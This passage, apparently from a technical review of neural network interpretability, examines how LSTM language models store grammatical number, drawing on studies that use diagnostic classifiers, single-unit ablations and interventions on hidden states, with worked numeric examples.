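Maheswaranathan and colleagues present their method as an alternative to interpreting single units. They argue that most units have no clear interpretation and that the few that do may be misleading. They cite earlier evidence that interpretable units are no more important to a network's performance than others. They also plot every hidden unit of an LSTM over one positive and one negative review, and the curves look too tangled to read.

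The tangle of curves is weak evidence against a sentiment unit, because one informative curve would be hard to spot among so many. The paper does not report how well the best single unit predicted sentiment or how closely the line's direction aligned with any one unit.

A single unit and a line can also be two descriptions of the same memory. Suppose a network with 256 units stores a score of 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. If the line runs along one unit's axis, that unit holds the whole score. If the line weights all the units equally, each holds a sixteenth of the score, because the squares of the weights must sum to 1. Suppose also that every unit has independent, normally distributed variation with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the second network, a threshold on one unit would classify only about 73% of reviews correctly, while a threshold on the position along the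 line would almost never fail. In the first network, the sentiment unit's value is the position along the line, so a threshold on that unit would almost never fail either.

In an intermediate case, a direction with one large component and many small ones would produce one strong sentiment unit and many weaker ones, which is roughly what Donnelly and Roegiest found in OpenAI's network. An LSTM's gates could also make the line more likely to lie along one unit's axis, as Radford and colleagues suggested for features in general.

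The networks also learned different tasks. A classifier trained on sentiment labels has to produce only one number at the end of a review, so it needs to retain little besides sentiment. OpenAI's network learned to predict the next character, which also requires information about spelling, grammar and topic. Its hidden states are therefore unlikely to collapse onto a single line, and a unit devoted to sentiment might be more useful when so much other information in the state is changing. A fixed-point search on that network could show whether its slowest directions include one for sentiment, and how much of that direction lies along unit 2388.

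## Diagnostic classifiers and the number-agreement task

The form of an English verb depends mainly on one word, whereas a review's sentiment depends on many. In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb is plural because its subject, *keys*, is plural. The singular noun *cabinet* is closer to the verb but doesn't affect it. A language model that matched each verb to the nearest noun would give *is* a higher probability than *are*. To predict *are* for the right reason, a model has to identify *keys* as the plural subject and retain its number until the verb.

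In the number-agreement task, researchers give a network the words before a verb and check whether it favors the correct form. The hardest cases have intervening nouns that differ in number from the subject. (Papers call these nouns "attractors", but they have nothing to do with line attractors.)

### Supervised networks and language models

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, collected about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia. They trained a 50-unit LSTM to predict from the words before a verb whether the verb would be singular or plural. It was wrong on only 0.83% of new sentences.

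Most of these sentences were easy, though. An LSTM given only the common nouns had an error rate of just 4.2%. But with four misleading nouns between subject and verb, the full network's error rate was 17.6%, while the error rates of networks given only nouns reached 84%. The full network was therefore using other words to identify the subject.

A 50-unit LSTM trained as a language model did much worse, with an error rate of 6.78% overall and above chance level on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google was wrong on 28.5% of sentences with one misleading noun. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict the next word was not enough to learn agreement.

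They also plotted the units of the supervised network on a few constructed sentences. One unit stored the number of *toys* throughout *the toys of the boy*, but switched to the number of *boy* in *the toys that the boy*, where the next verb agrees with *boy*. Another unit always stored the number of the main subject, and a third stored the number of the most recent noun. In a longer relative clause, the first unit gradually returned to the number of the main subject, and the network chose the wrong verb form. These units are interpretable, but they come from a small network trained only to predict number, and the paper reports no ablations.

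### Better language models and nonsense sentences

In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues obtained much better results from language models. They trained LSTMs with two layers of up to 650 units, using text from a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia for each language. Their English model came close to the supervised network on the 2016 test sentences.

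They also made a new test from sentences with at least three words between the two words that had to agree. To keep the model from relying on meaning, such as the fact that dogs bark and neighborhoods do not, they replaced the content words with random words of the same part of speech and grammatical form. For example, *It presents the case for marriage equality and states* became *It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds*.

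| Language | Original sentences | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on nonsense versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1% | 85.5% |
| English | 41 | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1% | 88.8% |

Italian speakers scored 94.5% on the original Italian sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, so the LSTM was only about three points behind them on each. The English result is less certain because there were so few original sentences.

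Model size seems to explain part of the difference from the 2016 result. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) trained language models of several sizes on the 2016 data. The table compares their error rates with the 2016 ones by number of misleading nouns. Some of the 2016 figures are read from a chart.

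| Language model | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 model, 50 units | 6.8% | 32.6% | about 50% | about 65% | about 70% |
| New model, 50 units | 2.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 26.1% | 34.65% |
| New model, 350 units | 1.3% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.7% | 13.8% |

The new 50-unit model made about half as many errors as the old one on the hardest sentences, and a quarter as many with one misleading noun, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Better tuning probably accounts for much of the improvement. When Kuncoro and colleagues retested the Google model, its error rate with one misleading noun was 8.0% instead of 28.5%. Neither size nor training can explain that difference, since the model was the same.

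### Surface rules that give the right answer

A network could score high without identifying the subject. In the 2016 test set, 94.7% of sentences have no misleading noun. Linzen and Baroni cite a separate study by Kuncoro and others that found LSTM language models give too much weight to the first noun of a sentence. A rule that always used the first noun would get *the keys to the cabinet are* right.

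Testing a model on nonsense sentences does not rule out heuristics such as making the verb agree with the first noun. Replacing every noun with another of the same number leaves the order of singular and plural nouns unchanged, so this heuristic gives the same answers on the original and nonsense sentences.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021), in *Are Transformers a Modern Version of ELIZA?*, measured how often simple surface rules predict agreement correctly. They used a French construction in which a past participle agrees with an earlier object, and tried four rules: agree with the first noun, the last noun, the last word marked for number, or whichever number has been more common so far. The last-noun rule was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 80.8% for an LSTM language model. The LSTM scored 96.4% on sentences where all four rules worked, but 34.9% where none did. Some of this drop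 may come from a preference for the singular, since the LSTM was right on only 51.6% of plural participles.

Networks can also misuse syntactic structure. In *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, Linzen and Leonard (2018) found that supervised LSTMs made many more agreement errors after *the demo tape that promoted the rock singers* than after *the demo tape from the popular rock singers*. People showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction.

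Linzen and Leonard traced the networks' errors to a bias toward short relative clauses. After *the lion that the tigers*, the next verb should agree with *tigers*. When the researchers lengthened the clause to *the lion that the extremely hungry tigers*, the networks more often predicted a singular verb, agreeing with *lion*, as if the clause had already ended. Language models may not make exactly the same errors, because these networks were trained only to predict number.

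### Two ways to do arithmetic

Error patterns can suggest what rule a network follows, but they do not show what information it stores from word to word. Hupkes and colleagues developed diagnostic classifiers to test detailed hypotheses about that information. They used the 15-unit GRU whose activation plots had been hard to interpret. The network read bracketed arithmetic expressions one symbol at a time and gave the answer at the end.

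The network could have reached the answer in at least two ways. In the recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately and combines the result with what came before. In the cumulative strategy, it keeps a running total for the whole expression and remembers whether to add or subtract the next number. For (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the two strategies store different values along the way:

| After reading | Recursive: value of current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
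|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | −1 |
| final bracket | −1 | −1 |

Hupkes and colleagues calculated both sequences for a large set of expressions and trained linear models to predict each from the hidden state. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier predicted whether the network should add or subtract the next number, with 93% accuracy on expressions of this length. The network therefore seems to keep something like a running total, which plots of single units had not revealed.

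The predictions did not fully match the cumulative strategy. The predicted total changed a little at every symbol, whereas a true running total changes only when a number arrives. The predictions were also poor for expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (5 − (2 + (3 − 7))), although these should be easy for the cumulative strategy because they never require it to recover an earlier sign. The experiment favors the cumulative strategy over the other, but the network may use a third that resembles a running total most of the time.

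### Following number through an LSTM

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied diagnostic classifiers to the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues. When Giulianelli's team ran the agreement test themselves, the LSTM scored 78.1% on the original sentences and 70.7% on the nonsense ones, slightly below the published figures.

The researchers ran the LSTM on 1,000 sentences with five words between subject and verb. At every word, they saved the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates from each of the two layers. They labeled every vector singular or plural to match the sentence's main verb, and trained a separate classifier for each of the ten components. They then tested the classifiers separately on sentences where the LSTM gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one and sentences where it did not. The table gives average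 accuracy over all time steps, where guessing would score 50%.

| Component | Layer 1, LSTM correct | Layer 1, LSTM wrong | Layer 2, LSTM correct | Layer 2, LSTM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 74% | 57% | 90% | 62% |
| Cell state | 76% | 58% | 91% | 65% |
| Forget gate | 69% | 55% | 86% | 61% |
| Input gate | 68% | 56% | 86% | 60% |
| Output gate | 69% | 56% | 87% | 60% |

Number was easiest to read from the second layer's hidden and cell states. The gates also carried information about number, which makes sense because the LSTM computes them partly from the previous hidden state.

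These classifiers had to work at every word, so they could miss information that changed form during the sentence. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier for each time step and tested it at all the others, a method they took from neuroscience. A classifier trained at the subject should still work three words later if the network encodes number along the same direction in activation space, but it will fail if that direction changes, even though the information is still there.

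In the test sentences, the subject was at step 0, a misleading noun at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the LSTM was correct, a classifier trained at any step from 1 to 5 worked well at the others, but classifiers trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The LSTM seems to represent number in one form at the subject and then in a more stable form until the verb. With the sentiment classifiers, too, a word's immediate effect could point in a different direction from its lasting effect.

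When the LSTM was wrong, the number signal was already weak at the subject and the following word, before the misleading noun appeared. After that noun, the classifiers' accuracy fell below 50%. A two-way classifier that is consistently below chance is usually picking up the opposite answer, so the state may have come to represent the number of the misleading noun. Giulianelli and colleagues instead interpret the result as an absence of information.

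The weak signal at the subject also has more than one possible explanation. The researchers chose these sentences because the LSTM had failed on them, so the sample probably includes more subjects whose number is hard to determine. Linzen and colleagues had found such subjects among their own network's errors, including *aircraft*, which has the same form in the singular and plural. In such cases, the LSTM may never have identified the subject's number.

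### Correcting the state at the subject

If the LSTM often fails because of a weak signal at the subject, strengthening that signal should help. Giulianelli and colleagues tested this by pausing the LSTM just after the subject and applying their classifiers to the hidden and cell states of both layers. They calculated the gradient of each classifier's error with respect to the activations and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the error. The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence without further changes.

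For a logistic classifier trained with the usual log loss, the correction is

$$h \to h + \eta\,(y - p)\,w$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights, $p$ is the probability it gives to "plural", $y$ is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and $\eta$ sets the step size, which was 0.5 in the experiment. Suppose that the subject is plural, $p$ is 0.4 and $w$ is (0.6, 0.8). The correction adds 0.3 times $w$, or (0.18, 0.24), and $p$ rises to about 0.47. The state moves towards "plural" but does not have to cross the boundary.

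| Test sentences | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense | 70.7% | 75.6% |

The classifiers also became more accurate at later words, including the classifiers for the gates, which the researchers had not changed directly. The correction therefore affected how the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence. It was also fairly specific. In *An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests*, the LSTM had given *suggest* a slightly higher probability than *suggests*. After the correction, it gave *suggests* a clearly higher probability, while the probabilities of the words between the subject and the verb barely changed.

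The improvement is less impressive as a count of sentences. On the 41 original sentences, the rise from 78.1% to 85.4% is a net gain of about three. On the 369 nonsense sentences, which were all variants of the same 41, the gain was 18.

### Did the classifier learn the property itself?

Memorization is also a concern for classifiers that predict grammatical number. If the state at the subject identifies the word the network has just read, a classifier could learn from its own training data that *keys* is plural and *cabinet* is singular, even if the network does not represent number.

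Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this effect with their random-label baseline, which they call a control task. They gave each word a random part-of-speech label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a classifier could learn the labels only word by word. The table compares accuracy on the real and random labels for classifiers trained on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs.

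| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two classifiers are almost equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the larger one is much better at memorizing, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change the comparison between layers. Linear classifiers were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but the difference between their accuracy on real and random labels rose to 31.4 points.

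Control tasks have their own problems. They give a word the same label every time, even a word like *love* that can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this makes them too unlike real language to be a good comparison. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the classifier alone. Researchers still use control tasks, sometimes adapting them to test a particular alternative explanation. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by position because a classifier might succeed just by recognizing where in a text a state came from.

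Giulianelli and colleagues did not use a control task, but two of their results make simple memorization less likely. Their classifier did much worse on the sentences where the LSTM failed, which would be unexpected if it had only memorized nouns, unless those sentences contained unusual nouns. Changing the LSTM's state along the classifier's direction also improved the LSTM's choice of verb, which memorization does not explain.

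A control task also cannot show whether a network uses the information. Linzen and Baroni describe a study in which McCoy and colleagues examined networks that turned statements into questions. Classifiers could identify both the auxiliary verb that should move to the front and an irrelevant earlier one, regardless of which one the network relied on. The intervention on the agreement LSTM is better evidence of use because it affected the LSTM's predictions.

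But the correction used the right answer, so it does not show how well the LSTM could do without help. The paper also reports no comparison with random directions, unlike the study of negation in sentiment classifiers. Random changes of the same size would probably not improve accuracy, but they would show how easily the choice of verb is altered. Pushing the state towards the wrong number would be another useful test, since accuracy should then fall.

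The correction also changed many units at once, so it does not show whether the LSTM stores number in a few units or spreads it over hundreds. Later studies of the same LSTM ablated its units one at a time and traced its choice of verb to particular words.

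## Number units and a syntax unit in an LSTM language model

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the English LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues one unit at a time. They found two units that carry the subject's number across an intervening noun and a third that may control when those two store it.

### Ablating 1,300 units one at a time

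Lakretz and colleagues numbered the units in the network's two layers from 1 to 1,300, so units above 650 belong to the second layer, whose hidden state produces the word scores.

Natural sentences differ in many ways, so the researchers used templates to generate their own. The simplest template gives sentences like *the boy greets the guy*, and others put adverbs, a name or a second noun between the subject and the verb. The researchers generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural. They then set one unit to zero throughout every sentence, measured how often the network still preferred the correct verb form, and repeated this for all 1,300 units.

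Two units stood out. The table gives accuracy on sentences with a second noun. A dash marks a drop in accuracy of less than ten percentage points.

| Example | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the boy near the car greets* | 99.2% | – | – |
| *the boy near the cars greets* | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| *the boys near the car greet* | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| *the boys near the cars greet* | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

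Ablating unit 776 hurt accuracy only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 only when it was singular. These were the only units whose removal consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the harder sentences. Lakretz and colleagues call them the plural unit and the singular unit, and together the long-range number units.

The units also mattered in some sentences without a second noun. In sentences like *the boy openly and deliberately greets*, ablating unit 988 lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 82%. With plural subjects, ablating unit 776 lowered it from 99.3% to 79.2%. In sentences with at most two adverbs and no *and*, no single ablation lowered accuracy much.

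Removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. Removing the singular unit, unit 988, had no similar effect, so a researcher who used only those sentences could have missed that unit.

### How the singular unit stores a subject

Lakretz and colleagues describe how an ideal singular unit would use its gates. It clears its old value at the subject, writes a new one only if the subject is singular, holds that value across other nouns, and outputs it just before the verb. The table traces such a unit through *the boy near the cars greets*. The values are illustrative, with gates rounded to 0 or 1, and the unit starts with 0.30 left over from earlier text.

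| Word read | $f$ | $i$ | $g$ | $c_t$ | $o$ | $h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.00 |
| boy | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| near | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| cars | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | −0.76 |

At *boy*, the unit replaces its old value with −1. The plural noun *cars* produces a candidate of 1, but the closed input gate keeps it out of the cell. The output gate opens at *cars* because the network predicts the verb at that step. If the subject were *boys*, the input gate would stay closed at the subject too, and the unit would hold 0 until the verb. The plural unit works the same way with singular and plural swapped, storing a negative value for *boys* and roughly 0 for *boy*.

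The two real units mostly follow this pattern. The main difference is that the input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In *the car drivers*, for example, the unit has to store the number of *drivers*, so the gate should not close right after *car*.

The stored value in the singular unit also falls below −1. A single write cannot produce a value that low, so the cell must combine writes from more than one step. One of these may come through the partly open gate.

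A negative hidden value can favor a singular verb because the unit's output weights to singular verbs are negative too. Each word's score includes the unit's hidden value multiplied by the weight from the unit to that word. Suppose the weight from unit 988 is −1 for *greets* and 1 for *greet*. A hidden value of −0.76 then adds 0.76 to the score of *greets* and subtracts 0.76 from the score of *greet*. The difference of 1.52 multiplies the odds of *greets* over *greet* by $e^{1.52}$, or about 4.6.

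The real weights have this structure. Unit 988 has negative weights to singular verbs and positive weights to plural verbs, and unit 776 has the opposite. Two arbitrary units plotted for comparison showed no such separation.

### Why zero is an ambiguous value

These units take a clearly negative value for one grammatical number and a value near zero for the other, which complicates the ablation results. Setting unit 988 to zero after a singular subject puts it in roughly the state it would have after a plural one, while doing so after a plural subject changes little because the unit is already close to zero.

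The ablations therefore do not show that the network uses unit 988 only for singular subjects. A value near zero in unit 988 may itself help the network choose a plural verb. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) used an attribution method that does not set units to zero and found that the same two units influence the verb for both singular and plural subjects.

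There is also some disagreement about which number the network prefers when it lacks information. The intact network did worse on *the boy near the cars* than on *the boys near the car*. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that it falls back on the plural form, which is more common in English because it is also the infinitive. But if that were so, removing the plural unit should do little harm when both nouns are plural, and accuracy on *the boys near the cars* fell by about 21 points. (The drop was under ten points when an adverb came before the verb.)

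In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) instead found evidence of a singular default in the same network. They measured how much each word contributed to the verb's score, and the subject contributed much more to plural verbs than to singular ones. A singular default would also explain why removing the singular unit did little harm when both nouns were singular.

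### Ten units that follow the latest noun

The network still handled the easiest sentences after any single-unit ablation, so it must also represent number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues removed units 776 and 988 from the recorded activations and trained a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the remaining units. They trained it on the network's response to the subject, then tested it at every word of sentences whose two nouns differed in number.

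They scored the classifier by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher "plural" score to a randomly chosen plural case than to a randomly chosen singular one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and consistently reversed answers give 0. The AUC stayed fairly high for several words after the subject but fell to 0 around the second noun, where the remaining units encoded the number of the second noun rather than the subject. Classifiers that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 remained accurate throughout.

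Lakretz and colleagues then identified ten individual units in the second layer that behave this way, which they call short-range number units. Each unit's AUC was above 0.9 at the subject and dropped to 0 when a noun of the other number appeared. The units' output weights also separated singular verbs from plural ones.

A simple example shows why the model can still choose the correct verb in easy sentences when any one unit is removed. Suppose positive values make the singular verb more likely, unit 988 contributes 3 after a singular subject, and each short-range unit contributes 0.2 after a singular noun and −0.2 after a plural one.

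| Sentence | All units | Without 988 | Without one short-range unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the boy greets* | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| *the boy near the cars greets* | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.2 |

In *the boy greets*, the latest noun is the subject, so both kinds of unit indicate the same number and either is enough to select the verb. In the longer sentence they indicate different numbers, and removing unit 988 reverses the result. The real network still chose the correct verb in 54.2% of such sentences without unit 988, so the short-range units cannot have determined the verb in every case. A default toward singular verbs may have helped.

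Lakretz and colleagues confirmed the role of the ten short-range units by ablating them all at once, first alone and then together with units 776 and 988. Both ablations lowered accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than ablating random groups of the same size did (1,000 random groups, p < 0.01 for each type of sentence). They do not report the size of the drops, so it is unclear how much the network depends on these ten units rather than others.

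When the intact network chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always still encoded the right number. The researchers report this as a qualitative observation and suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed the long-range ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Giulianelli and colleagues, whose classifiers fell below chance after a misleading noun when the network was about to make an error. Those classifiers had access to units 776 and 988, so they should have been able to recover the right number if it was there. They may have given more weight to the many units that had switched to the wrong number, or natural sentences may cause errors in a different way.

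### A unit that tracks the wait for the verb

The number units need to store the subject's number at the right time and keep it unchanged until the main verb. Their gates must therefore receive some information about the structure of the sentence. To find units that could provide this information, Lakretz and colleagues measured how deeply each word is nested in the grammatical structure.

They counted open syntactic nodes, which are roughly the phrases that have begun but not yet ended. In *ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing*, the count rises from 1 at *ten* to 6 at *teachers*, then drops to 2 at *are* because the long subject phrase has ended.

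Later words tend to be more deeply nested, so a regression could predict depth from word position alone. To prevent this, the researchers sampled 4,033 word positions so that every depth from 3 to 8 was equally common at every position from the 7th word to the 12th. They then trained a linear regression with a squared penalty on its weights to predict depth from all the hidden units. It explained 85% of the variance in depth on new data, and adding word frequency to the regression made almost no difference.

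A small group of units had unusually large weights, more than three standard deviations from the mean. To check whether the network uses these units, the researchers ablated them together and compared the result with ablating each of 1,000 random groups of the same size. Accuracy fell significantly more than with the random groups on the natural sentences (p = 0.024) and on three of the four types of template sentence with mismatched nouns. On the fourth type, *the boys near the car greet*, the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

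Unit 1150 is the only unit in the group with an easily interpretable pattern. Its activity rises after the subject, stays positive until the main verb and then drops sharply. This holds when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between, and even when two nouns and two verbs do. A unit that switched off at the next verb would drop too early in these sentences, so the pattern is good evidence that unit 1150 tracks the main clause.

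### Remember and update signals

If unit 1150 controls the number units, it should have strong connections to their gates. Lakretz and colleagues multiplied each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity, then compared unit 1150's weights with those from the other units in the layer. The table gives the results as z-scores (standard deviations from the mean).

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
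|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

These weights are extreme, and their signs fit the proposed role. Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, so it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which Lakretz and colleagues call a "remember flag". At the end of the dependency, the unit becomes negative and the effects reverse. This "update flag" lets the number units clear their old value and store a new one.

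For example, suppose that unit 1150 has a value of 0.8 and weights of 5 to the forget gate and −5 to the input gate, and that the other inputs to the gates cancel out. A gate's value is $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, where $x$ is its total input. The forget gate is then $\sigma(4)$, or 0.98, and the input gate is $\sigma(-4)$, or 0.02. About 95% of the stored value remains after the three words *near the cars*. If unit 1150 is −0.8 instead, the forget gate is 0.02 and the input gate is 0.98.

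Unit 1150 cannot control everything, because the singular unit's input gate has to open for *boy* but not for *boys*. That information must come from the word itself, through the first layer.

Units 776 and 988 also seem to suppress each other. The weights from each unit to the other's input and forget gates are positive. Each unit is negative when it stores a number, so it pushes the other's gates towards 0. This should help prevent both units from signaling at once.

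These claims do not all have the same kind of support:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Units 776 and 988 affect the choice of verb | Ablation of each unit |
| Short-range units help with easy sentences | Ablation of all ten together |
| Syntax units help with hard sentences | Ablation of the whole group |
| Unit 1150 controls the gates of 776 and 988 | Weights and activity |
| Units 776 and 988 suppress each other | Weights and activity |

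The role of unit 1150 is the least certain part of the account. When the researchers ablated each of the 1,300 units individually, removing unit 776 or 988 reduced accuracy to chance, but removing unit 1150 did not. In the example above, setting unit 1150 to zero would leave both gates at 0.5. After three words, only an eighth of the stored value would remain, mixed with new values from each word. The real number units probably have other inputs that help set their gates, so unit 1150 may be only the strongest of several controls.

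A more specific test would cut only the connections from unit 1150 to the gates of units 776 and 988, then check whether those two units still hold the subject's number. The paper does not report such a test. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network relies to some extent on syntactic structure rather than only on surface rules. The evidence supports this modest claim, mainly because unit 1150 handles intervening verbs correctly and the group ablation hurts agreement.

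### Searching for groups of units

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that share a job, and there are too many combinations to test them all. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, therefore used gradient-based training to search for a small group of units that could reverse the network's choice of verb. Their intervention replaces the hidden state $h$ with

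$$\hat{h} = (1 - m) * h + m * b$$

where $m$ is 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest, and $b$ holds the values to give them. Training chooses both $m$ and $b$, with a limit on the number of selected units. The method does not assume that zero means "off", and it amounts to clamping a few units at learned values.

Applying the same intervention at every word reversed the verb choice in over 99% of sentences, using about three units on average. Across 25 runs, the search always selected unit 776 but selected 988 in only 44% of them. It also always selected units 79 and 498, and sometimes 224 and 630. Judging by their numbers, these four units are in the first layer, and none had stood out when Lakretz and colleagues ablated units individually. This supports the concern about single-unit ablation, although the network may not normally need a unit that can help reverse a choice.

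The learned values also show that zero was a questionable choice for unit 776. The search set this unit to an average of −1.00 to push the verb toward one grammatical number and 0.52 to push it toward the other.

When De Cao and colleagues then limited the intervention to the subject, it needed five units and reversed 88.8% of choices. All five were in the first layer, and none was unit 776 or 988. The absence of those two makes sense because the intervention changes only the hidden state. Unit 988 keeps the subject's number in its cell state, which a brief change to its hidden value would not erase. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the units they found help start the memory, while other units or cell states maintain it.

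Adding a penalty for changing the network's other predictions barely affected how often the intervention succeeded, which suggests that these units do little besides track number. The method worked about equally well on five networks trained from different random starting points, and the intervention at the subject used an average of 4.7 units.

### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz and colleagues say they replicated their main English findings with other random seeds and settings, but give no figures. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) reported a much fuller replication in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They studied the Italian LSTM released by Gulordava and colleagues and trained 19 more on the same text, changing only the random starting weights.

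The test sentences had the same structure as the English ones, such as *il ragazzo accanto alla donna conosce* ("the boy next to the woman knows"). Ablating a single unit did not reduce any of the 20 networks to chance performance. The researchers therefore ranked each network's units by how much removing them hurt performance, then ablated the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, average accuracy fell to chance after two ablations, and every network reached chance after fewer than four. With more ablations, the average fell to about 10%, so the damaged networks usually chose a singular verb. Accuracy stayed higher for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The Italian networks seem to treat singular as the default and use their most important number units mainly to signal a plural.

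The researchers also plotted the gates and cell state of the most important units. In 19 of the 20 networks, they found the same basic mechanism as in English, with an input gate that opens at the subject and a forget gate that stays open until the verb. Seven of these had a two-sided code, in which one unit stores a positive value for one number and a negative value for the other. The other 12 had one-sided units for the plural.

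Unit 815 in the network of Gulordava and colleagues takes positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% when a singular noun followed a plural subject, but only from 98% to 95% when a plural noun followed a singular subject. A network that defaults to singular verbs can often choose them correctly without this unit.

One-sided codes for number also appear in recent transformers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found neurons that respond strongly to plural subjects but respond to singular subjects no more than to non-nouns. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found that plural features control the verb more effectively than singular ones.

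The second most important unit in the Italian network held the plural less reliably than unit 815, and the third did not carry it across long sentences. The network also had ten short-range number units. The researchers did not look for syntax units in Italian because they lacked suitable materials. They infer that such units must exist, since something has to control the gates, but the replication does not test the English account's claim about syntax units, which is the part that most needs testing.

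### Gender units

Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender, so the researchers could test a second grammatical feature. In *il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso* ("the boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective must be masculine *basso* rather than feminine *bassa*, despite the feminine noun just before the verb.

The results were similar to those for number. Ablating one unit sharply reduced average accuracy across the 20 networks. After three ablations, it was 56% for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52% for the reverse. In the network of Gulordava and colleagues, unit 1100 held a positive value for feminine subjects and a negative value for masculine ones until the adjective. Unlike with number, ablating more units did not push accuracy below chance in either case, so there was no clear default gender.

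The networks therefore repeatedly learned to store a simple grammatical feature in a few units, although nothing in their training required it. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates encourage this, much as Radford and colleagues suggested for the sentiment neuron. But all 20 networks were LSTMs with the same settings, so the study cannot separate the effect of gates from that of the task. A natural next step would be to train networks with and without gates on the same text.

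## Nested sentences as a test of the number-unit account

Each long-range number unit in the English and Italian LSTMs stores the number of one subject until its verb arrives. But in some sentences, two subjects appear before either one's verb. In *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020) argued that a network with so few number units should have trouble with such sentences.

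In *the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids*, for example, the outer verb, *avoids*, agrees with *son*, and the inner verb, *loves*, agrees with *girl*. The number units hold the number of *son* until *avoids*, so they are already in use when the network reads *girl*. The short-range units switch to plural at *fathers*. The network should therefore do well on the outer verb and badly on the inner one, even though the outer verb is farther from its subject.

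In this sentence, the network could still choose *loves* correctly by accident, because *son* is also singular. The table shows which verb each kind of unit should favor as the other two nouns vary.

| Words before the inner verb | Correct verb | Long-range units favor | Short-range units favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the son that the girl next to the father* | loves | loves | loves |
| *the son that the girl next to the fathers* | loves | loves | love |
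| *the son that the girls next to the fathers* | love | loves | love |
| *the son that the girls next to the father* | love | loves | loves |

In the last row, both kinds of unit favor the wrong verb, so accuracy should fall below chance. If the network had only lost the number of *girls*, accuracy would be at chance.

### Four kinds of Italian sentence

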